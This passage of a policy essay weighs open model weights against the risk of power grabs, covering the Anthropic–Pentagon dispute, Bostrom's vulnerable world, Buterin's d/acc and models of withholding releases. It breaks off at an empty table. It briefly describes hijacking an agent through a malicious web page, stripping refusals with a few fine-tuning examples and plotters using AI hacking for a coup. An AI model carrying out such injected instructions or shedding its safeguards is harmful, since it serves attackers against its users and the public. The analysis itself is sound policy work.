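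An attacker who cannot change a model can still manipulate it through what it reads. Buterin quotes security researchers who took over OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a model act on its user's computer, by having it summarise a malicious web page. One group found malicious instructions in about 15% of the add-ons it examined. Buterin's own agent can read his messages and send messages to him, but it needs his approval for each message to anyone else. He wants both a person and a model to approve risky actions, because people and models tend to make different mistakes.

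A private advisor could also isolate its user. People can choose the model that agrees with them most and instruct it to agree even more, and someone who always hears that they are right has less reason to listen to colleagues or newspapers. A population with millions of flattering advisors would be hard for one ruler to capture, but it might also struggle to agree on what the ruler had done, and citizens and soldiers need that agreement to resist together. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar hope instead that agents will take over the tedious work of organising collective action. The persuasion experiments tested neither possibility.

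The most obvious limit is that few people run their own models. Hundreds of millions use hosted chatbots, which are more convenient. Even Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar assume that few users will build their own agents, and they expect small companies to offer agents based on open models instead. Customers would still depend on a company, but they could switch to another that ran the same weights. Buterin suggests that friends who cannot afford a powerful laptop buy one computer together and connect to it remotely.

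Even if only a minority of people run local models, they could help everyone else. Newspapers, unions and opposition parties could compare a hosted assistant's answers with those of several open models and report suspicious changes. Their reports would help only if they reached people who get their news from that assistant.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Most people will probably keep using hosted assistants, so lawmakers could require those assistants to serve their users' interests. Lawyers and trustees already have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests before their own. A similar duty for AI companies could forbid them to hide options from users or present their owners' politics as neutral advice. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents carry digital credentials, which could certify that an agent is bound by such a duty. They also discuss independent audits of large platforms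 and a ban on platform-controlled agents in sensitive areas such as banking, but doubt that the United States will regulate platforms this way.

A duty of loyalty would protect people who never install anything, and it would cover the most capable models as well as those that fit on a laptop. The duty alone would not make a model loyal, because researchers still cannot guarantee that any agent, including a local one, serves its user's interests.

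Enforcement would also come late. xAI said the May 2025 change to Grok violated its policies, yet the change reached users for hours. A court could punish a company for such a change afterwards, but only if someone noticed it and could prove who was responsible. Subtle changes would be harder to prove, especially if the company kept the only records.

Such a law would work better against the head of an AI company than against a head of state. Users could sue a company, and a regulator could fine it. A president who controlled the regulator could have it ignore violations that helped him, or treat criticism of the government as disloyal advice. Citizens would then get more protection from a model they already had than from a right they would need to enforce against their own government.

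## How open weights can help the group that wants power

A president who wanted to rule without limits could download the same open models as the citizens trying to stop him, so publishing weights might help him more than it hindered him.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up four powers that can restrain a government: refusing it as a customer, monitoring its use, training the model to decline illegal orders, and withdrawing the service. For example, an interior ministry might want AI to read private messages and list everyone likely to organise a protest. A closed developer could reject the contract or close the account later, and the model might refuse. If the ministry runs an open model on its own servers, the developer can't block or monitor its use, and the ministry can remove the model's safety training, including any training not to help with coups.

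A ruler who replaces his officials with a closed model still needs the cooperation of the company that supplies it. The company's managers and engineers can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, as the officials once could. With an open model, he needs only a few technicians of his own to run it.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two had worked closely until then. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

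The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out.

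The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. Both sides therefore claimed to oppose much the same things, but they disagreed about who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump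 ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others cut off Claude within days, while the military had six months to phase it out.

Officials still wanted Anthropic's product. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, his under secretary emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

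Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She struck down the label under one law and blocked the wider bans. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the label under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case depended on a definition of risk that requires an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military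 operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The department can therefore keep Claude out of defence contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted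 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### How much control Anthropic had

The court record weakens the claim that closed developers can supervise a government. The department ran Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on its own systems through partner companies. Anthropic could not see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

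| Check | Ordinary closed service | Claude Gov | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the customer away | Yes | Only for new contracts and new models | No |
| Monitor use | Yes | No | No |
| Train the model to decline | Yes | Yes | Only until someone removes the training |
| Withdraw the service | Yes | Not for a model already installed | No |

The ban on surveillance was a contract clause, and Anthropic would have learned of a breach only from someone inside the department. Its main leverage was the ability to refuse to supply the next model, which would take effect slowly. A government cut off by its supplier would keep a working model that fell further behind each month, much like a government that relied on open models. For reading intercepted messages, a year-old model might be good enough.

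Training was the other check that still worked, and the appeals court counted it against Anthropic. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited times the model had declined government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved the problems. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that officials may now be able to use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs. If so, a developer could lose its defence business for training its models to refuse orders it considered illegal.

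The department could have avoided the argument by using OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published in August 2025. They come under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. An agency can copy the model files to a network with no internet connection and run them there without accepting the rules for OpenAI's hosted services. OpenAI would have no contract to enforce and might never learn that the agency was using its model. Grogan adds that the agency would not have to worry about a vendor's finances or whether the vendor's staff had security clearance.

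The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks include Nvidia, with its open Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models. The technology site TechSpot reports that the department can inspect and modify such models to suit particular military uses. This is useful to a legitimate army, but it would also let a usurper's engineers remove a model's refusal to fire on civilians.

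Open weights also remove a source of warning. Because Anthropic refused, the public learned what the department had asked for, and a court examined the two sides' emails. An agency that quietly downloads a model has no supplier who might object, so only its own staff could warn the public.

### Small groups that want to seize power

Open models could also help plotters who do not yet control a government. Every person who joins a plot might expose it. If each of n members independently has a probability p of reporting the plot, the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, a plot of 50 people would stay secret about 8% of the time, and one of 10 people about 60%. AI that can do the work of specialists therefore makes a plot easier to hide, as well as cheaper, because fewer people need to join.

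Hacking is the clearest example. Officers planning a coup might want to cut the links between loyal units, silence a broadcaster or black out part of a capital. Until recently they would have needed a team of expert hackers, any of whom might have reported them. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. When Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, plotters would have needed someone inside one of them to use it. With an open model of similar strength, they would need only a server. GLM-5.3, an open model, came close to Mythos within about five months. The danger would grow if armies came to rely on autonomous weapons, since a few people could then disable another unit's machines or take them over.

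But plotters who caused a blackout would still need armed men, access to the right buildings and a believable claim to have won in order to take power. Open weights supply none of these, so they are most dangerous in the hands of people who already have all three, such as a faction in the army or the security service. Cutting other units' communications would especially help such a faction, because soldiers who cannot reach each other would not find out that most of them oppose the coup.

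Restricting the model also has drawbacks. If one company decides who may use the best hacking tools, it also decides which hospitals, banks and ministries can prepare against them. The company becomes an obvious target for plotters, who might pressure its managers or place someone on its staff.

Whether publishing a model's weights raises the total risk of a takeover depends on how many groups gain the means to attempt one and how far each group's chance of success falls. Suppose that a single group with exclusive access has a 2% chance of attempting a takeover and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. If publication instead gives the means to 1,000 groups, each with a 0.1% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries, the expected number of successful takeovers is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.01, so the risk is about the same. With 2,000 such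 groups, the risk would be about 2%, even though each attempt is far less likely to succeed than one made with exclusive access. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Publication reduces the risk only if defenders improve enough that the chance of success falls by a larger factor than the expected number of attempts rises.

### When a refusal stops a government

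A determined government can often get around a company's refusal. It can try to compel the company, as Hegseth threatened to, or buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Warren's office complained in the letter that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse. The German broadcaster DW reported that the agreements were for "lawful operational use", close to the wording Anthropic had rejected.

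When a government has many willing suppliers, one company's refusal delays and embarrasses it, and open weights add little to what it can already get. The objection to open weights is much stronger when closed suppliers could deny a government a strong model. A ruler under sanctions, with few chips and no laboratory, could not easily train one, and American companies might all decline to serve him. An open model would still do the work of a capable police analyst for him, if he could find the chips to run it. If American companies jointly refused to support domestic surveillance, the government could also fall back on the best open model. A refusal by every closed developer can deny a government only the capabilities that open models lack.

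The refusal also depends on protection from the courts. Anthropic could hold out partly because a judge first suspended and then struck down the widest bans. Under a ruler who ignored judges, executives would face prison or the seizure of their company, and most would probably comply. A developer's refusal is therefore most useful early in a slow takeover, while the government is testing what it can get away with and still obeys rulings against it.

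### Who should have the veto

Critics of Anthropic reject the idea that a company should be able to stop a government. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of vital military technology keeping control over that technology's lawful uses.

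The under secretary's account of the negotiations supports this concern. He says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack should not have to wait for a company's approval. But apart from the usage limits, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military decisions.

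Forethought's list of people likely to seize power begins with the leaders of AI projects. A laboratory head who could decide which ministries had working AI could bargain for favours or paralyse a government that tried to investigate him. Open weights would protect the state against this, because officials could switch to a model he did not control. But they would also weaken the company as a check on the president, so whether publishing the weights is better depends on whether the laboratory head or the president is more dangerous at the time.

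Limits that a company publishes in advance are easier to defend than exceptions it grants by telephone, because everyone can see what the company has refused and courts can interpret the contract. A statute would be better still, because a congressional ban on the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared would apply to the department whether it used Claude, gpt-oss or a model it had trained itself. The ban would protect people only as long as someone enforced it against the executive.

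### What opponents gain from the same weights

Supporters of open weights point out that the opposition can download the same models as the government. But only the security service has intercepted messages for a model to read, and the opposition can't use its own copy to stop the service from reading them.

The case for open weights is strongest where the government would have good AI anyway. The Pentagon already has eight suppliers on its classified networks, so it gains little from one more open release, while a newspaper or a state attorney general gains a model that no federal order can switch off. In a country whose ruler could not otherwise get a capable model, an open release gives one to both the ruler and the ruler's opponents. The ruler can probably put it to use first, because the ruler already controls the police files and the prisons.

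## Catastrophic misuse and the case for central oversight

Some people who download an open model may want to kill as many people as they can. If AI made that easy, a government might have to monitor everyone closely enough to stop them, and its leaders could use the same powers to stay in office. Critics of open weights worry most about such attacks, while many supporters worry most about the surveillance.

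### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck rather than care for the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Nobody can put a ball back, because inventions cannot be undone.

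Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, Szilard could not warn other physicists without spreading the secret, and someone would soon rediscover it anyway. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

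Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

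He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The AI parallel for rival powers comes from his paper, and the others are illustrations.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A public model guides amateurs through making a pandemic virus |
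| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer | Rival developers launch a superintelligence before it is safe |
| 2b | Many people each do a little damage, which adds up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of users' agents gradually make online information useless |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people set off by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | A developer publishes a model with a dangerous flaw that its testers missed |

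Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. He argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing people's motives would do little because one destructive person might be enough. He guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the first type of risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining options are policing that stops people before they act and a global authority that can compel states.

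Ordinary policing would not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. If the police caught 99% of them before they attacked, more than 80 would still succeed.

To show what sufficient policing might look like, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, which alert an officer to suspicious activity, and the officer can send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would have to build it in advance, since they might have only hours or days between the discovery of an easily made weapon and its first use. One lax country could endanger all the others, so a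 global authority might have to force every state to take part.

Bostrom admits this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". It could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the system's operation, but leaves open how well that would work. He also argues that a well-meant system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. He reaches no overall verdict, because he deliberately leaves out most of the arguments on the other side.

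A surveillance system in which software does most of the watching would be very useful to a would-be ruler, because a few loyal officers could run it.

### What changes when copies circulate

A government can enforce a ban on AI help with pathogens by giving orders to a few developers of closed models. Once a model's weights are public, the government has to enforce the ban against everyone who has a copy and a machine to run it on.

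Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove an open model's refusals. He also cites a study in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train further. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness, but their developers can inspect the examples or stop offering the service. Licences are a weak substitute for that control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, mentions allegations that Chinese users adapted Meta's models for military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

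Releases are also hard to prevent when many developers can make them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release. Bostrom's general rule is that an action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it alone. If ten companies had equally dangerous models and each independently had a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A law in one country would not cover them all.

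Unlike Bostrom's glass and battery, a large published model needs expensive chips to run, and someone who asks it how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and skill. Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against dangers whose ingredients are scarce. Publishing a model therefore creates a black ball only if the model helps people so much that the other requirements no longer stop them.

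In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. He is right if the danger lies mainly in the model, but where an attacker still needs something besides the model, a law can control that instead.

### Buterin's programme

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes to make attacks fail without watching everyone. He set out the idea in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Unchained, he complained that too many plans from both camps in the AI debate meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

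Buterin calls his programme "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people and choosing those that do not need a central authority to run them. His *d/acc* (2025) covers defence against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information.

He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus from a single breath. Laboratories soon publish open instructions for making a vaccine. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak fades within two months. For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others and air filters halve that to two. If 60% of people then stopped catching the virus and passing it on, each infected person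 would infect 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 others, and the outbreak would shrink. Stopping it would not require finding out who released the virus or watching anyone.

Buterin also argues that free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, in his view, people face constant danger until someone offers to protect them and makes himself their permanent ruler. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. Even someone who cared only about power grabs would have reason to worry about terrorists, because a frightened public might accept a ruler it would otherwise reject.

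He objects to strong central control because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. The origin of Covid is disputed, and the WHO's mistake is evidence that central bodies can be wrong, not that they become tyrannical. He is more convincing about armed forces. He thinks they are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety laws.

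An overseer who could prevent all misuse would have to know what everyone, including the opposition, did with their computers. It would be the ruler that supporters of open weights fear. But a body that only tested models before release would have much less power, so Buterin's objection does not apply equally to every kind of oversight.

The main weakness of his programme is that it may take too long. Critics told him that AI might match human abilities within three years and far exceed them three years later, too soon to rebuild the world's defences. He found this the most compelling objection he had received. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that the same rapid progress would also speed up defence. He expected that if AI had cured cancer and ageing by 2029, people in 2030 could wear a device that made and injected protection against any infection. He noted that his arguments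 about biology did not cover "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, or killer drones the size of mosquitoes.

Like Buterin, Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. But he doubts that this is enough if the protective ones are much harder to develop, or if attackers keep the advantage even when both sides have the best possible technology. Which of them is right depends on the kind of attack.

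### Hacking and biology compared

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to find the same software flaws, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. The defenders Anthropic selected used Mythos Preview to find flaws and fix them before the public had anything comparable. In mid-2026, open models were also still months behind closed ones in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

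However, a fix protects people only once they install it. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from published Firefox fixes. Even if defenders win in the long run, they may suffer badly for months after a strong model becomes public.

Defence looks harder in biology than in software. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that capable models may help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use. People can copy a software fix in seconds, but a vaccine needs testing, factories and staff to inject it.

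A single biological attack could do far more damage than a small nuclear bomb. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, but if it were a virus that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would collapse within a few years unless its governance changed.

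| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs beside a model | A computer and a way into the target | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| How defenders respond | Find and fix the flaw | Detect the disease, filter the air, vaccinate |
| What slows them down | Users who do not install the fix | Trials, factories and construction work |
| Warning from smaller attacks | Frequent | Rare |
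| Plausible worst case | Failure of hospitals, banks or power grids | A pandemic |

The first row of the table gives the main reason for hope in biology, which is that a model only gives advice and past attackers have mostly failed. Buterin's air filters would also avoid part of Amodei's problem, because a filter works on a new virus before anyone has identified it. But fitting filters in most buildings would take years, and defenders would need to finish before the dangerous model became public.

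The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could guide an amateur through making a virus. But one general-purpose model may do both. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer. If such methods let developers leave dangerous biological knowledge out of the published weights, releasing the rest would be less risky.

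### Waiting for a first limited harm

Scott Alexander proposed in August, on Astral Codex Ten, that people worried about AI safety should let the dispute over open weights take its course. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last. He thinks politicians would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them, so people who want prevention should save their effort for dangers where a first, smaller disaster would come too late to serve as a warning.

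Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI could take over without warning, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He expects criminal hacking, by contrast, to cause billions of dollars in losses and then a ban on open models, long before the internet collapsed. He expects the same pattern with bioterrorism, though with less confidence. He notes that the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that anthrax, ricin and botulinum do not spread well. AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

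Alexander's strongest objection to his own plan is that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so nobody might attempt one while AI takes terrorists from twice to about a thousand times as effective. That increase takes nine doublings. For a rough calculation, suppose that terrorists attempt one attack a year on average, at random times. If their effectiveness doubled every four months, the increase would take three years and the chance of no attempt would be e^(−3), or 5%. If it doubled ten times as fast, the increase would take less than four months and the chance would be 74%. The inputs are invented, but the result suggests that Alexander's plan depends on AI progress staying near its present pace. His answer to the objection is that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments.

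Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. A ban would not remove the copies already in circulation, so waiting is safe only if the models already released cannot be used for an attack much worse than the first.

If a government banned open models in a panic, it and a few companies could be left as the only holders of strong AI, when few people would dare to object. Bostrom's argument for building safeguards in calm times applies here.

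Alexander's test also applies to power grabs, though he does not discuss this. Plotters hide until they are ready, as he expects a hostile AI to do, and nobody gets a second chance after a successful coup. By his own reasoning, safeguards against a power grab have to be in place beforehand. He does value what open weights might protect, and thinks their supporters deserve a chance to show that people can enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen rather than corporate serfs".

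### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Withholding a model gives defenders time only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or find a foreign substitute. Opportunists misuse AI only when it is easy to get. Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect their own systems.

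Each group's wait for a substitute is random. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years. If a model adds q units of capability, publishing it today adds the following amount to what the group would otherwise expect to have after t years:

q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative starting values are λ = 0.95 and q = 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries, and λ = 0.70 and q = 0.95 for defenders. After one year, they give these results:

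| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.47 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0% | Almost all of it |

Publication helps defenders slightly more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage opportunists do and how well defenders use what is published.

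Commey compares four policies by their net benefit to society. With the starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish it (−1.067). Publishing at once with safeguards comes close (−1.112), followed by permanent controlled access (−1.459) and publishing with minimal restrictions (−1.955). The units have no meaning outside Commey's analysis. Commey assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though users can remove them.

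The ranking changes easily with the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, controlled access was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. These percentages describe only the combinations he chose to test, so they are not probabilities.

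The model also shows how long a head start needs to be. If defenders finish their protection at a rate of μ a year, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before publication, τ years away, is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Defenders had a head start of about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. With Commey's starting value of μ = 2.5, a five-month head start gives them a 55% chance. A slow organisation with μ = 0.5, facing adversaries who find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, has an 11% chance even with a full year's head start.

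Two of Commey's assumptions matter especially for power grabs. He allows for a one-time loss from controlled access, such as political capture of the provider, but sets it to zero in his starting values. Raising it reduced the share of cases where controlled access was best from 25.8% to 12.7%. He also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, when a Chinese company publishes a comparable model, both groups get it on the same day, so an American company that withheld its own has delayed both equally.

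### Testing before release

Özcan and colleagues would have the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release each model. Amodei says the mandatory tests he wants would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too.

Testing is the last chance to stop the release of an open model, and users may later make the model more capable than it was during testing. Testers therefore need to try what an attacker would try. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it did some of this by training the model further for harmful purposes and testing the result, according to Commey.

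Whoever runs the tests can also decide which models the public may have. A president who controlled the testing agency could call a model dangerous, keep it from everyone else and go on using it himself. Published criteria, a right to appeal to the courts and testers who do not all answer to the executive would make this harder, just as sharing a model with several trusted parties would.

### Controlling chips in place of weights

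Bostrom's advice to restrict scarce materials could also apply to advanced chips, since only a few factories can make them, while anyone can copy weights. Gomes wants an international institution, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, to oversee his proposed limits on unapproved computing. He argues that restricting the models alone would push users to foreign providers and informal channels, where nobody can supervise them. Smugglers can evade controls on chips too. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

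Buterin distrusts central power, but he would accept one form of chip control if legal liability proved too weak. Every industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare for a dangerous advance. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

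The signatures would work for all chips or none, so a ruler could not switch off a newspaper's servers and keep his own running. An authority that approved individual users, as in Gomes's scheme, could do that. Buterin's design would still fail if an army had chips without the lock, which armies would probably demand. A pause would also stop the servers that courts and newspapers used to resist a takeover, while a ruler's police and soldiers could keep working.

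Chip controls are better at slowing development of the next model than at preventing misuse of a published one. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If only 1% of them kept running, they could still support about 170,000 copies of Kimi K3, and a terrorist would need only one copy.

### Which kinds of oversight survive

Publishing a model's weights ends any supervision that relies on users accessing the model through its developer. Other kinds of supervision still work, and some would be more useful than others to someone who wanted to seize power.

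| Oversight | After the weights are public | What a would-be ruler could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses or records requests | Impossible for downloaded copies, though hosting companies can still do it | Spy on opponents or cut them off |
| Developer withdraws the model | Impossible | Take the model away from opponents |
| Tests before release | Possible only for the next model | Keep strong models from the public |
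| Checks on laboratories and DNA orders | Unaffected | Very little |
| Control of large data centres | Mostly unaffected | Switch off opponents, unless the control covers everyone equally |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | Possible if investigators can find the user | Prosecute opponents selectively |
| Surveillance of the whole population | Possible, and easier to justify | Find and stop almost any resistance |

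Checks on laboratories provide the most safety for the power they give a central authority. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people buy their own synthesis machines, and having some laboratories check their staff's backgrounds. These checks would work against an attacker whichever AI model he had used, and a list of people who order DNA would be almost useless to a dictator.

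Hacking has no similar physical step to control. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally responsible if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He would also hold users liable and, if they cannot pay, the companies that run or build the models. Courts can apply such rules to an open model's users without controlling the model, although anonymous attackers and armies would often escape liability.

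These measures would fail if a published model let someone make a mass-killing weapon from ordinary materials at home. Governments would have no scarce ingredient to control and no developer to supervise, and they would face the choice Bostrom describes between accepting repeated disasters and watching everyone.

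## Whether a world with many strong AI holders is stable

Suppose that no disaster provokes the ban on open models that Scott Alexander expects, developers keep publishing strong models, and many states, companies and other organisations have the chips to run them. The world would then be multipolar, with several independent actors having comparable AI. For open weights to work as a safeguard, these actors would have to stop any one of them from taking over, year after year, without doing comparable damage in other ways.

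### How many others must unite

A simple condition illustrates the problem. The other actors can check the strongest one, the leader, if

c × P ≥ a × L

L is the leader's power and P is the combined power of everyone else. The others coordinate a share c of their power, and a is the attacker's advantage. If a is 1, attack and defence are equally hard. If a is 2, the defenders need two units of power to stop each unit the leader uses.

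Suppose the leader has 40% of all power and the others have 60%. If a = 1, the others need c × 60 ≥ 40, so those who act together must hold at least two thirds of the others' combined power. If a = 1.5, all of them must join. If a = 2, even an alliance of all the others would fail, because it would need 133% of their combined power.

| Leader's share of power | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
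|---|---|---|---|---|
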